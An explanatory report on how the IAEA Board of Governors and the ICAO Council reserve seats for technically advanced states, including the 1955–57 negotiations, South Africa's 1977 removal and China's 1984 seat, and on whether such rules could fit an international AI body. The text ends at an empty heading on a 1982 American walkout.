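# Seats reserved for technically advanced states in the IAEA and ICAO, and whether the same rules could seat an AI body

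## Reserved seats for technically advanced states: the basics

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) are intergovernmental organisations within the United Nations system. The IAEA, in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and applies safeguards, the inspections and material accounts its staff use to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Through ICAO, in Montréal, governments agree on common technical rules for international flight. Each organisation has a large body that includes every member state and a small executive body that includes only some. Each also reserves some seats on the executive body, called technology-weighted seats in this report, for states that lead in the technology or industry concerned.

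The IAEA's large body is the General Conference, which had 182 members in September 2026 according to allAfrica's *Angola Elected Atomic Energy Agency Board Member*, and its small body is the 35-member Board of Governors. ICAO's large body is the 193-member Assembly, and its small body is the Council, which grew from 36 members to 40 in November 2026. *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (Thome, 2026) lists all 40.

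The IAEA and ICAO each have two bodies mostly for practical reasons. The IAEA's General Conference holds one regular session a year, which lasted five days in 2026, and ICAO's Assembly normally meets every three years. An inspector who finds unexplained uranium in February needs someone to report to before September, and a meeting of 182 delegations is a poor place to go through the evidence. The IAEA's Board generally meets five times a year, and the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, makes the Council a permanent body responsible to the Assembly. The drawback is that, at any time, about four in five member states have no vote in the body that runs the organisation.

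### What the IAEA Board decides

Each year the outgoing IAEA Board fills the designated seats on the next Board, choosing members for their advanced nuclear technology. The General Conference elects members to the remaining seats. *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024), a briefing from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, lists 13 of the 35 seats as designated.

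The Board's most serious power is to act against states that break their safeguards commitments, under Article XII of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the staff and must pass the report to the Board. The Board decides whether the state has failed to comply. If so, it calls on the state to fix the problem at once and reports the case to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. If the state still does not act within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the agency's assistance and call for the return of materials.

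The General Conference has very little say over findings of non-compliance. It approves most of the agency's reports to the United Nations, but Article V exempts reports of non-compliance. It can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote, but only if the Board recommends it. A state without a Board seat therefore has no vote on whether any state, including itself, has broken the rules.

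The threshold for such a finding is also low. Each Board member has one vote, and most questions other than the size of the budget need only a simple majority of those present and voting. Eighteen of the 35 votes are always enough for that, and fewer are enough when some members abstain. *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant on the election of 11 new members in September 2026, uses Iran as its example of the issues they will handle. In June 2024 the Board passed a resolution requiring Iran to give a technically credible explanation for uranium traces at two undeclared sites. In June 2026 all 35 members received a draft of another resolution on Iran.

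Budget decisions follow a different procedure. The Director General prepares the initial estimates, the Board settles the amount by a two-thirds majority, and the General Conference then approves the budget or returns it with recommendations, but cannot change the figures itself. The two-thirds rule means the designated members could block a budget by voting together. If all 13 voted against it and everyone else voted for it, the 22 votes in favour would fall two short of the 24 required. Such a bloc is unlikely because it would have to include both Russia and the United States, so the calculation is more useful for showing how much weight these seats carry than for predicting votes.

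The Board also appoints the Director General for a four-year term, with the approval of the General Conference, and the Director General works under the Board's authority and control. *Board of Governors*, the IAEA's own summary, adds that the Board approves safeguards agreements and the publication of safety standards, and is the first to consider membership applications. Under the Statute, the General Conference can discuss anything within the agency's scope, but on most matters it can only make recommendations, or accept or refuse what the Board sends it. That is hard to reconcile with the allAfrica report's description of the Conference as the agency's principal policy-making forum.

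Elected members of the Board serve two years, and the Statute bars nearly all of them from re-election to the same category for the following term. Designated members serve only one year, but the Statute doesn't limit how many times the outgoing Board can choose them again. A designated seat is therefore worth more than an elected one, even though both carry the same vote, because its holder can follow a case such as Iran's from beginning to end.

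### What the ICAO Council decides

The ICAO Council's most important power is adopting the international Standards and Recommended Practices, which govern the technical side of international flight. It attaches them to the Chicago Convention as annexes. The Convention gives this power to the Council, not the Assembly. A commission of aviation experts recommends changes, but the Council appoints its members and makes the decision. According to ICAO, the Council also appoints the Secretary General, who runs the staff, and may issue condemnations or call for investigations into aviation matters of high concern. Under the Convention, it manages the organisation's finances and reports states that infringe the treaty.

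The Council also rules on disputes between states. Under Chapter XVIII of the Convention, if negotiation fails to settle a disagreement about what the treaty means or how it applies, any state concerned may ask the Council to decide. The losing side has sixty days to give notice of an appeal, either to an arbitral tribunal or to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. The formal penalties are serious. If the Council has decided that an airline is defying a final ruling, every member must close its airspace to that airline, and the Assembly must suspend the voting power of a state in default.

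States rarely use the Council's dispute procedure, according to a working paper that ICAO (2022) circulated at its Assembly that year. *The Legal Concerns of the Settlement Disputes by the Council*, a law-journal article, cites the small number of cases in eighty years as proof that member states do not welcome the rules. That is weak evidence, because a state can go to the Council only after negotiation has failed. Few cases might equally mean that negotiation usually works, perhaps because the Council is available if it fails. Either way, governments are unlikely to seek a Council seat mainly for its role in disputes. The standards are a steadier source of influence, because every airline that flies abroad has to take them into account.

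The ICAO Council is also less independent of the Assembly than the IAEA Board is of the General Conference. The Assembly can amend the budget as it sees fit before approving it, while the General Conference can only accept its budget or send it back. The Assembly can delegate powers to the Council and revoke them.

The voting rules also differ, which affects the value of a seat. The ICAO Council needs a majority of all its members to make a decision, now 21 of 40, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A Council member may not vote on a dispute it is a party to. The IAEA Statute's article on the Board has no such rule, and a Board member keeps its vote even when the Board is examining that member's conduct. The Chicago Convention also lets any member state without a seat join the Council's discussion, without a vote, when a question especially affects its interests.

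### Equality against capability

The IAEA and ICAO both start from the principle that states are equal in law whatever their size. The IAEA Statute bases the agency on "the sovereign equality of all its members", and each member has one vote in the General Conference. The Chicago Convention likewise gives every state one vote in the ICAO Assembly. Applied strictly to each organisation's executive body, the principle would suggest filling every seat by open election or rotation, so that a state with no reactors would have the same chance of a seat as one with fifty.

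An agency of this kind depends on a few of its members far more than on the others. The IAEA was meant to receive nuclear material, equipment and technical information from its members, and most of them had none to give. The Statute's rule for entry into force reflected this. Eighteen states had to ratify it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. A nuclear agency without these states would have had little to work with. They could also leave later, since the Statute allows a member that will not accept an amendment to withdraw.

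Two arguments for reserved seats are often confused. The first is that a body that judges inspection reports or writes technical standards needs members with the expertise to understand them. The second is that states with the leverage to ignore or leave an organisation must have a guaranteed say if they are to stay. These arguments can favour different states. A country with excellent laboratories and a single power station has expertise without much leverage, while a large uranium producer may have leverage without much expertise. Under the IAEA's formula, producing source material (uranium, thorium and their ores and concentrates) counts as part of being advanced. The choice of argument affects what to measure, which is a large part of why "most advanced" has been so hard to define.

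But states without the technology also live downwind of reactors and underneath flight paths. They are often the ones inspected under a safeguards system, and a Board made up only of nuclear powers would be asking them to accept judgments from a body they could not join. In *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, Mayhew (2026), a researcher at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, uses the IAEA's archives to show that developing countries pressed for fair representation before the agency existed. Mayhew traces three questions through the seventy years of debate that followed: how many seats each region should have, which seats the Board and the Conference should each fill, and what qualifies a state for a seat. Even the elected seats are not open to every member. A state must belong to one of the agency's regional groupings to stand for election, and Mayhew counts 12 members that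 belonged to none in September 2026.

Technical capability helps a state get a seat on the IAEA Board or the ICAO Council, but each member has one vote, however advanced it is.

### Four ways of giving weight to capability

At the IAEA, the outgoing Board decides which states are the most advanced and designates them as members of the next Board. The choice therefore rests with a small group, several of whom are choosing themselves, which makes the outcome predictable and keeps the leading states in place. It also leaves little room for objections on grounds other than technical advancement. When the Board designated its members for 2026–27 in June 2026, the European Union declared it unacceptable that Russia, a designated member, continued to violate the territorial integrity of another member state. In the same statement, published by its diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026), the EU acknowledged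 that the designation followed from the Statute.

ICAO's treaty reserves seats for certain types of state, and the full membership votes on who fills them. In September 2025, for example, the Assembly held one ballot for states of chief importance in air transport and another for states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, according to ICAO (2025). Voters may consider anything, including a candidate's foreign policy, which gives weak states a real say over strong ones. A state can be important in air transport and still lose, but ICAO explains that a country that fails in one category may seek election in another.

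A third method is to rank states by a published figure, which leaves governments little room for judgment. In the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the ban on those weapons, some of each region's seats go as a rule to the states with the most significant chemical industries, according to internationally published data. A state that stands to lose its seat still has good reason to question both the choice of figure and how the data are collected.

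The remaining method, weighted voting, changes how much each member's vote counts rather than who gets a seat. In the International Monetary Fund, a member's votes rise with its quota, the sum it subscribes to the Fund. This departs from one state, one vote more openly than the other methods do. A state that falls in the ranking loses some votes but keeps its seat.

These methods can be combined. For example, an assembly might elect members from a shortlist based on a published figure, or an outgoing board might have to justify its designations with statistics. The methods differ in who has discretion and how much.

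### Why AI proposals cite the two agencies

People who propose an international body for artificial intelligence often use one of these two agencies as the model. The IAEA appeals to those who worry most about catastrophic misuse or loss of control, because it inspects a technology with both civilian and military uses and can report violations to the Security Council. ICAO appeals to those who think mainly of safety standards, because it writes common rules for an industry whose companies operate across borders. AI also has the uneven distribution that led to reserved seats in these agencies. Only a handful of countries are frontier AI states, meaning that their developers train models at or near the highest measured capability, but the consequences reach every country. Anyone proposing "an IAEA for AI" would also have to decide who sits on its board, and a formula written for reactors and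 uranium is not enough to determine that by itself. The question is whether the IAEA's or ICAO's way of choosing its leading states could be used to choose the members of an AI body, and whether the states left out would accept the result.

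## How the IAEA's seat formula was negotiated, 1955 to 1957

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that governments pool some of their uranium and fissionable material (the enriched uranium and plutonium that fuel reactors and bombs) in an international agency, to be shared out for peaceful uses. The United States first tried to settle the details with the Soviet Union alone, but those talks had stalled by the summer of 1954, and it decided to carry on without the Soviets if necessary. According to the State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956), a confidential background paper, the United States approached Britain and Canada first, then brought in France and the two chief uranium producers, Belgium and South Africa. It later added Australia and Portugal so that the group would include every country outside the Soviet bloc that produced uranium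 in quantity. These eight governments negotiated the first draft of the agency's statute, and four of them were included because they produced uranium.

### The 16-seat draft

The eight argued more about the Board than about anything else. They expected a small number of states to supply the agency's materials and technical help, and thought it unrealistic to ignore this in deciding who would run it. One idea was to weight each country's vote by the size of its contribution, but experts advised that contributions were too hard to value. Another was to make Canada, France, the United Kingdom and the United States permanent members. The negotiators dropped this too, partly because other countries would probably develop important programmes and partly because a permanent member might end up contributing very little. A more awkward problem was that all eight wanted to be permanent members.

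Their compromise was the draft of 22 August 1955, which provided for a Board of 16. Five designated seats would go to the most important contributors of technical assistance and fissionable material, and another five to states chosen from the principal producers and contributors of source material. The General Conference would elect the other six. The ten designated seats were enough for all eight drafters.

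The United States sent the draft to 84 governments, and 40 commented. Mayhew quotes several replies. Israel complained that no major international organisation used "so tortuous a method" of choosing its governing body. Burma and Denmark objected to the seats for producers of nuclear material, which Burma thought could lead to a "monopoly" by some countries, while Denmark foresaw "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". Egypt argued that if superiority in atomic energy was going to earn a seat, the countries claiming it should have to prove it. That was the most practical of these objections, but Article VI of the final text contains no statistical test and no procedure for challenging a state's claim to be advanced.

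The Soviet Union replied in October 1955, proposing that the permanent members of the Security Council also be permanent members of the Board, and that India, Indonesia, Egypt and Romania join them on the first Board. It argued in the same note that no country should have a privileged position in the agency.

### Belgium and India in Washington

The General Assembly debated the plan that autumn, and many governments complained that they had too little say in it. The United States responded by inviting Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union to join the original eight at a meeting in Washington, which opened on 27 February 1956. The proposals ranged from 16 seats to 24. Most participants accepted that the main contributors should have designated seats. They disagreed about the uranium producers and how many seats the General Conference should fill.

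On 17 March, Belgium's delegate argued that there would be no agency without source material, so the countries that produced it should have seats "as a right accruing to them as producers". This argument has a gap, because it is based on what producers would contribute to the agency, but the right would belong to any producer, including one that sold all its uranium elsewhere.

At the same session, India's delegate warned that if a few industrially advanced countries also dominated the Board, the atomic age would bring "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Under the draft, the Board would decide which projects received help, and countries receiving help would have to accept safeguards on it, while countries that only supplied material would not. India therefore worried that the suppliers would both decide who got nuclear fuel and inspect how it was used.

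Wadsworth (1956), who led the American delegation, called the Board the hardest issue of the meeting in his confidential report to the Secretary of State. India and the Soviet Union wanted more weight for geography. The five uranium producers (Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Portugal and South Africa) insisted equally on protecting their own position. The United States wanted a majority of what Wadsworth called "technically qualified responsible members". The meeting broke off on 21 March so that delegations could bargain in private, and reconvened on 18 April.

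India resolved the impasse by combining its earlier suggestion of eight geographic areas with technical qualifications. The leading nuclear states would have seats, as would the most advanced state in each area they left uncovered. The United States and eight others accepted this on condition that the Board had two more seats. One was for a supplier of technical assistance, which they expected to be a Western European country for the first few years, and the other was an additional elected seat, probably for Latin America. India said that the additions upset the geographic balance. It voted against the technical assistance seat and abstained on both the other seat and the formula as a whole, although it had proposed most of the structure.

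All 12 delegations voted for the Statute as a whole that day, and the State Department's *Draft Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956) contains the 23-seat formula in the form that became law. The new text also changed the condition for a designated seat. Instead of having to contribute to the agency, as the 1955 draft required, a state had to be among the "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source ...", a condition it could meet without giving the agency anything.

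### Failed amendments in New York

More than 80 states met in New York from 20 September to 26 October 1956 to approve the Statute. They proposed five amendments on who would sit on the Board, and none succeeded. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957), a law-review article by two former advisers to the American negotiators, records what happened to each.

Denmark and Iran sponsored an amendment to bring contributions back into the choice of the most advanced members. The Danish delegate said that nobody in the room would want such a member on the Board if it was unwilling to contribute. South Africa replied that contributions were difficult to evaluate and that it was unclear which transactions should count. Experts had raised a similar objection to weighted voting. The objection was fair, but "most advanced" is not obviously easier to evaluate, and nobody had proposed a way to do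 so. The sponsors withdrew the amendment.

The Philippines proposed abolishing the three seats reserved for source-material producers and the technical assistance supplier, and having the General Conference elect three members instead. This would have given elected members a majority on the Board, with 10 designated and 13 elected members instead of 13 and 10. The Philippines did not press for a vote, saying it wanted to cooperate with any project that might lead to the agency's creation.

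Two amendments concerned Africa and the Middle East, which the draft treated as a single area. Liberia proposed splitting it in two so that each half would have a guaranteed elected seat, but the amendment lost by 31 votes to 15, with 20 abstentions. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria proposed keeping the eight areas but reserving two elected seats for Africa and the Middle East. Mexico warned that Latin America would ask for the same if this passed. The vote on this second amendment was tied, 26 to 26, with 18 abstentions.

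The amendment was further from passing than the tie suggests, because any change to the draft needed a two-thirds majority. Smith (1956), in *Observations on the IAEA Conference*, a confidential American memorandum, credits this rule with keeping the text largely intact, since an amendment needed more than 55 votes. He adds that the conference adopted about half of the sixty or so amendments it voted on, but none that the United States opposed.

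The United States and the Soviet Union both opposed any change to the Board. According to Smith, the Americans feared that reopening the formula would delay or even wreck the conference, while the Soviet Union was protecting the special place that the text gave Poland and Czechoslovakia. The Americans also had reason to be satisfied with the Board, because Wadsworth had calculated in April that at least 13 of its 23 members could be relied on to work with the United States. India defended the text this time too. Its delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, said that the formula was the product of give and take, and that India could not expect changes to the parts it disliked without others asking for changes too. Article VI passed by 71 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions.

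The critics did win two concessions. First, the General Conference would consider a general review of the Statute, including the composition of the Board and in particular the source-material seats, at its fifth annual session. The other concession concerned the Preparatory Commission, the temporary body that would choose the first designated members. It consisted of the 12 drafters and six states elected by the conference, all six from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

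### The 1957 formula and the first Board

The Statute came into force on 29 July 1957. The Preparatory Commission designated 13 members of the first Board that August, and the General Conference elected the other ten in October. Mayhew lists all 23 members.

| Seats | Basis in Article VI | First holders |
|---|---|---|
| 5, designated | Most advanced in atomic technology, including the production of source materials | Canada, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States |
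| 5, designated | Most advanced in each area without a member among the top five | Brazil, South Africa, India, Australia, Japan |
| 2, designated | Other producers of source materials | Czechoslovakia, Portugal |
| 1, designated | Supplier of technical assistance | Sweden |
| 7, elected | One from each area except North America | Argentina, Italy, Romania, Egypt, Pakistan, Indonesia, South Korea |
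| 3, elected | Not tied to an area | Guatemala, Peru, Turkey |

The drafters had rejected permanent seats because nobody could predict which states would be ahead in the long run. Having the outgoing Board choose the most advanced states every year solved that problem, at least on paper. But the Board could choose the same states each time, and Bechhoefer and Stein concluded that the top five were in effect permanent members for as long as they kept their lead, whether or not they contributed anything. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore had the same claim to a seat, although the United States had offered the agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 by the end of the New York conference and the Soviet Union had offered 50 kilograms of fissionable material in 1955. Smith complained that the Soviet Union was under no obligation to contribute at all.

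The article did not fix the size of the Board either. The Board had 23 members in 1957 because the five leading states came from three areas (North America, Western Europe and Eastern Europe), leaving five areas that each needed a member. If India had replaced France among the top five, the leaders would have covered four areas, leaving four to fill, and the Board would have had 22 members.

Unlike the other seats, the two source-material seats were open only to four states named in Article VI: Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal. A state that held one could not return in the same category the following year, so the four states had to alternate in pairs. Once Czechoslovakia and Portugal had served, only Belgium and Poland were eligible for the next Board, which left the outgoing members no choice of successors.

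These seats were an extra reward for supplying uranium, which already counted towards being "most advanced". The reward made some sense while uranium was scarce and a new agency expected to need it. But the delegates in New York already thought many more states would become large producers within five years, so they agreed to review these seats. Naming four countries in the treaty was a poor way to allow for that, because a fifth producer could be added only by an amendment approved by two-thirds of the General Conference and ratified by two-thirds of all members.

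The technical assistance seat went to a different kind of state. Bechhoefer and Stein mention Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands as countries with considerable nuclear skill but no source material of their own. This was the only designated seat open to such states, which were not advanced enough to lead Western Europe, and it also had to change hands every year.

### A criterion the drafters already met

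Eleven of the 13 designated members, all but Japan and Sweden, had taken part in the Washington meeting that wrote the rule. Belgium was the only one of the 12 drafters without a seat, and its turn on the rota was a year away. The Preparatory Commission designated the members, and 12 of the 13 sat on it, including Japan, which was one of the Commission's six elected states. Sweden was the exception.

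The American side foresaw this result. In his report of 26 April 1956, five months before the New York conference opened, Wadsworth listed the 13 states he expected the new rule to seat. He named ten outright, and all ten were designated members in 1957. He also correctly predicted that the source-material seats would go to Belgium or Portugal and to Czechoslovakia or Poland, and that the technical assistance seat would go to an advanced state that was "probably Scandinavian".

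This does not prove that the drafters rigged the rule. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom would have ranked highest on almost any measure, and several of the 12 were taking part in the negotiations because of their nuclear programmes. The case for rigging is stronger for countries lower on the list, whose seats depended on how the drafters drew the categories. Brazil, South Africa, India and Australia qualified because each led an area, and India had proposed the areas. Portugal and Czechoslovakia qualified because the text named them. The eight original drafters had all wanted permanent seats, and the formula came close to providing them. Six could expect to be designated every year, and Belgium and Portugal would take turns. The drafters had written the formula to fit countries they already had in mind, and "most advanced" was vague enough to cover most of them.

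The outcome was much harder to control for seats filled by a vote of the whole membership. Wadsworth expected Africa and the Middle East to have three seats on the first Board, but the area got two. Morocco stood for one of the three elected seats not tied to an area and lost. South Africa told the Board in 1961 that the drafters had reached an unwritten understanding that one of those seats would go to Africa and the Middle East and two to Latin America. Some governments denied any such agreement. Wadsworth didn't mention one in his forecast, but his figures for the two areas exactly match the claimed split, which is some evidence that the expectation existed in April 1956. The dispute led to the Board's first enlargement a few years later.

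Delegations spent much of the first General Conference waiting for the Board to finish its closed meetings, and the United States Delegation (1958) reported that 36 of them were largely idle and uninformed in the meantime. The Dutch, whom the Americans considered one of the ablest delegations there, asked the Board to let states without a seat send observers. The Board agreed to one from each member state. The Dutch still said they would pay only their compulsory share of the budget, and make no voluntary contribution, until they had seen what role the agency gave to members that were not on the Board.

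## How the IAEA Board designates the most advanced states each year

Two amendments have changed the 1957 formula. The first, which took effect in 1973, abolished the seats for source-material producers and the technical assistance supplier, and raised the number of places for the world's most advanced members from five to nine. The second raised that number to ten to make room for China. The IAEA's Statute now requires the outgoing Board to designate "the ten members most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", and then the most advanced member in each area where none of those ten is located.

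The eight areas are North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. As in 1957, the number of designated seats depends on how many areas the ten most advanced states come from. There are 13 designated members today, so the ten must come from five areas. These are presumably North America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, the Far East, and the Middle East and South Asia, where India leads. That leaves one seat each for Latin America, Africa, and South East Asia and the Pacific.

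### The yearly timetable

The Board must designate members at least sixty days before the General Conference's annual session in September. That puts the deadline in July, so the Board decides at its June meeting. The states it chooses serve from the end of the September session until the end of the next one.

Article VI has no rule about who proposes the names. Governments do not have to apply or submit evidence about their nuclear industries, and nobody has to report on the candidates. According to Mayhew, the area groups decide among themselves whose turn it is for an elected seat. No rule provides for sharing the designated seats, so that must depend on similar private understandings.

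The Board designates members by simple majority, and members whose own seats are at stake can vote. If all 35 members vote, the 13 designated members need support from at least five of the 22 elected members to reappoint themselves. Each elected member can vote on two lists. For example, a state that joined in September 2026 can vote in June 2027 and June 2028 before leaving that September. Elected members have little reason to object unless they could plausibly claim to be the next most advanced state, and few could.

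### A list that hardly changes

Mayhew gives the Board's membership in 1957, 1963 and 1973. The table leaves out the source-material and technical assistance seats.

| Year | Seats for the most advanced | Holders |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 10 | Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Japan, South Africa, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States |
| 1963 | 10 | Same as 1957, except Argentina in place of Brazil |
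| 1973 | 12 | Same as 1957, plus Italy and West Germany |

With China added, the 1973 list has 13 states and is close to today's designated membership. Eleven states now routinely hold designated seats: Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Argentina and Brazil share the twelfth seat, and several Western European states take turns in the thirteenth.

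Argentina and Brazil share one designated seat, but their arrangement keeps both on the Board permanently, because the one that is not designated holds an elected seat. In 1957, 1963 and 1973 both were on the Board, one designated and the other elected, and they had swapped places each time. The bar on immediate re-election does not prevent this, because it covers only the elected category. One can serve a two-year elected term while the other is designated twice in a row, and then they can trade. As a result, one of Latin America's five elected seats always goes to Argentina or Brazil, which leaves four for the region's other members.

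Some of this stability reflects the industry itself. Nuclear programmes take decades to build, and the United States, Russia, France and China would be near the top of any reasonable ranking. But the list has also been stable where the ranking is less obvious. Germany closed its last power reactors in April 2023 and has kept its seat, while South Korea, which has more than twenty reactors and exports them, still has to stand for election. Germany's seat can be defended, since the country still enriches uranium and makes reactor fuel, and "advanced in the technology" need not mean generating the most electricity. But the Board doesn't have to publish a ranking or give reasons for its choices.

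The Board doesn't say which members are among the ten and which are there as leaders of an area. Mayhew notes that the Board's report to the General Conference made this distinction only for the first Board, in 1957. A state that is falling behind can therefore move from one group to the other without any announcement. The area rule also protects some members from competition. Australia can keep its seat by being more advanced than the other states in South East Asia and the Pacific, even if South Korea is more advanced than Australia. South Korea is in the same area as China and Japan, so it has to make the top ten to be designated.

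### The charge of permanent membership

The drafters of the Statute had decided against permanent members, but governments were soon describing the designated members that way. In 1969, when a committee of the Board was reviewing Article VI, the United States referred to "11 de facto permanent members". That was close to the 1963 figure of ten designated seats with no limit on redesignation. Pakistan told the committee that if the Board had to have permanent seats, only the nuclear-weapon states could claim them. It proposed giving them such seats openly, but found little support. In the 1970 debate on enlarging the Board, Poland and Czechoslovakia also spoke of "permanent seats" when they argued that Western Europe would have too many.

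Since 2015 Iran has made the same complaint to the General Conference in stronger terms. Mayhew reports that it objected to the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technically advanced states. In Iran's view, this put the more representative General Conference below a body on which most members could never sit. The United Kingdom replied that the Board was "the Agency's highest policy-making body". The United States said the amendment approved in 1999 was the right way to change the Board's composition.

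Neither reply answers Iran's charge. The British reply addresses the Board's powers, not how it chooses its members. The American reply relies on an amendment that still isn't in force and would increase the number of designated seats, which Iran objects to, from 13 to 18. But Iran goes too far in suggesting that most states can never join. The General Conference elects 22 of the 35 members, and it elected Iran in 1977, according to the IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* for that year. Unlike the United States, though, Iran had to leave the Board when its term ended.

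The term "self-perpetuating" is also only partly right, because the designated members need votes from elected members every year. In 1977, South Africa did not get enough votes.

### South Africa loses its seat, 1977

South Africa had held Africa's designated seat since 1957. On 28 September 1976 the General Conference adopted a resolution titled *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors*, which asked the Board to review this designation (IAEA, 1976). The Conference gave several reasons: the UN General Assembly and other bodies had condemned apartheid as a crime against humanity, South Africa did not cooperate at all with the rest of Africa on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, and its government could not claim to represent Africa's legitimate interests in the agency.

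The resolution did not claim that any other African state had more advanced nuclear technology. The same day, South Africa's delegate argued in *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (IAEA, 1976) that the law allowed the Board to consider only a state's location and its technology, including its production of source materials, and that no General Conference resolution could change that.

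On the text alone, South Africa had the better argument. Article VI calls the elected members "representatives" of their areas, but a designated member only has to be the most advanced state in its area. The General Conference treated the designated member as Africa's representative. Article VI.A.1 goes by where a state is located, so South Africa still belonged to the area, although a supporter of the resolution might argue that it did not because the African group had shut it out.

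In June 1977 a divided Board voted not to redesignate South Africa and chose Egypt instead. According to the IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1978), Zambia's delegate thanked the members who had voted to remove South Africa and urged those who had sided with it to join the majority. He also wanted the Board to amend the Statute so that the agency could expel South Africa.

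That year's dispute over the credentials of South Africa's delegation, the documents authorising it to represent its government, shows how governments divided. The IAEA records that the United States, the United Kingdom, West Germany and Japan wanted the committee to check only that the documents were in order, without judging the government that had issued them. Indonesia, Egypt, Sudan, India, the Soviet Union and Hungary opposed this. In October 1974 the United States, Britain and France had used their Security Council vetoes to protect South Africa's membership of the United Nations. All three also had designated seats on the IAEA Board, but those seats did not give them a veto.

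Egypt already had a seat on the Board when it became a designated member. The IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976) shows that the General Conference had elected it to a seat open to several areas, for a term ending in 1978. The Conference then gave that elected seat to Senegal, so the net effect was that Senegal joined the Board and South Africa left.

South Africa's nuclear technology was far more advanced than Egypt's. Egypt had a small research reactor supplied by the Soviet Union. South Africa was a major uranium producer with a larger research reactor, its own uranium enrichment process and a nuclear power station under construction. Its delegate listed these assets at the September 1977 General Conference and said that the Board "had acted illegally", according to the IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1978). Article XVII of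 the Statute allows disputes about the Statute's meaning to go to the International Court of Justice. South Africa did not take the case there, so the Board's decision stood without court review.

### The weapons programme

In the same speech the delegate denied a Soviet claim that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test and repeated his government's assurance that it neither had nor intended to develop a nuclear explosive device. The assurance was untrue. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the government had decided in 1974 to develop a small nuclear arsenal and had completed six weapons, which it had since dismantled.

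The loss of the seat therefore cannot have caused the weapons programme, which was already three years old. By De Klerk's account, South Africa spent those three years secretly pursuing nuclear weapons while holding a guaranteed vote on the body that judges safeguards violations. Zambia's suspicions were therefore well founded, although its reading of the Statute was weak. South Africa wasn't breaking the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), because it had not joined it. But the case shows a weakness in a purely technical criterion, because the uranium enrichment that made South Africa more advanced, and so better qualified for the Board, also produced the material for its bombs.

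South Africa remained a member of the agency, and inspections at its declared reactors continued. In 1979, the General Conference again debated South Africa's credentials and rejected them, although the Director General had reminded delegates of the inspections. The IAEA records him saying that inspectors had applied safeguards to the country's only operating reactor since June 1965. They would also apply safeguards to two power reactors due to start in 1981, under an agreement that the Board had approved in September 1976.

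Without a Board seat, South Africa had no vote on how the agency dealt with it. In September 1984 the Board approved a joint report with the Director General, *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (IAEA, 1984). The next year the General Conference voted 88 to 0 to demand that South Africa open all its nuclear installations to inspection (Los Angeles Times, *World Atom Agency Asks End to Nuclear Ties With S. Africa*). South Africa accepted full inspections only after joining the NPT in 1991.

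South Africa regained its seat on the Board in the mid-1990s, after apartheid had ended. Its technical case for the seat had been at least as strong in 1977, but its government had changed since then. South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, now describes the seat in *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* as Africa's only designated one, held because of the country's advanced nuclear infrastructure. In 2016 the Board elected South Africa as its chair for the first time since 1959, according to SAnews' *SA elected as chair of IAEA Board of Governors* (2016).

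The Board has not removed another designated member over its politics since it replaced South Africa. When the European Union objected to Russia's designation in June 2026, the EU accepted that the designation followed from the Statute, which is essentially the reading South Africa had defended fifty years earlier. Russia's position is also stronger under the formula. South Africa held its seat only as Africa's most advanced state, so the Board could replace it by naming another African country. To remove Russia, the Board would have to find ten states ahead of it and a more advanced state in Eastern Europe, which would be hard to defend even if the Board stretched the criterion.

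### China gains a seat, 1984

China joined the IAEA in 1984, and nobody doubted that it was among the most advanced members. Giving it one of the nine seats for the most advanced states in the world would have displaced another country. In June 1984 the Board instead recommended an amendment raising the number to ten, "unanimously and even without any discussion", according to a Board record that Mayhew quotes. The General Conference approved the amendment that September.

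China took a designated seat that year, which increased the Board from 34 members to 35. But the amendment did not take effect until 28 December 1989, when enough states had ratified it. Until then, the Statute still provided only nine seats for the most advanced states.

The old formula already allowed China to be designated without anyone losing a seat. Suppose India had been one of the nine and China took its place. The Middle East and South Asia would then have had no member among the nine, so India would have qualified again as the most advanced state in that area, and there would have been 13 designated members. Whether the Board reasoned this way is unclear, but the result fits the text. It also shows why not saying which group each member belongs to is useful to the Board, since India could have dropped out of the top nine without any public announcement.

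Members agreed quickly on China, whereas the dispute over elected seats had by then lasted seven years. The formula's vagueness helped, because nobody had to prove that China was more advanced than a particular rival. More importantly, existing members gave up almost nothing, since the amendment added a seat and the Board could include China without deciding which other member was the least advanced. China was also a nuclear-weapon state with a permanent seat on the Security Council, so an agency responsible for safeguards had good reason to want it on the Board.

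### The American walkout of 1982

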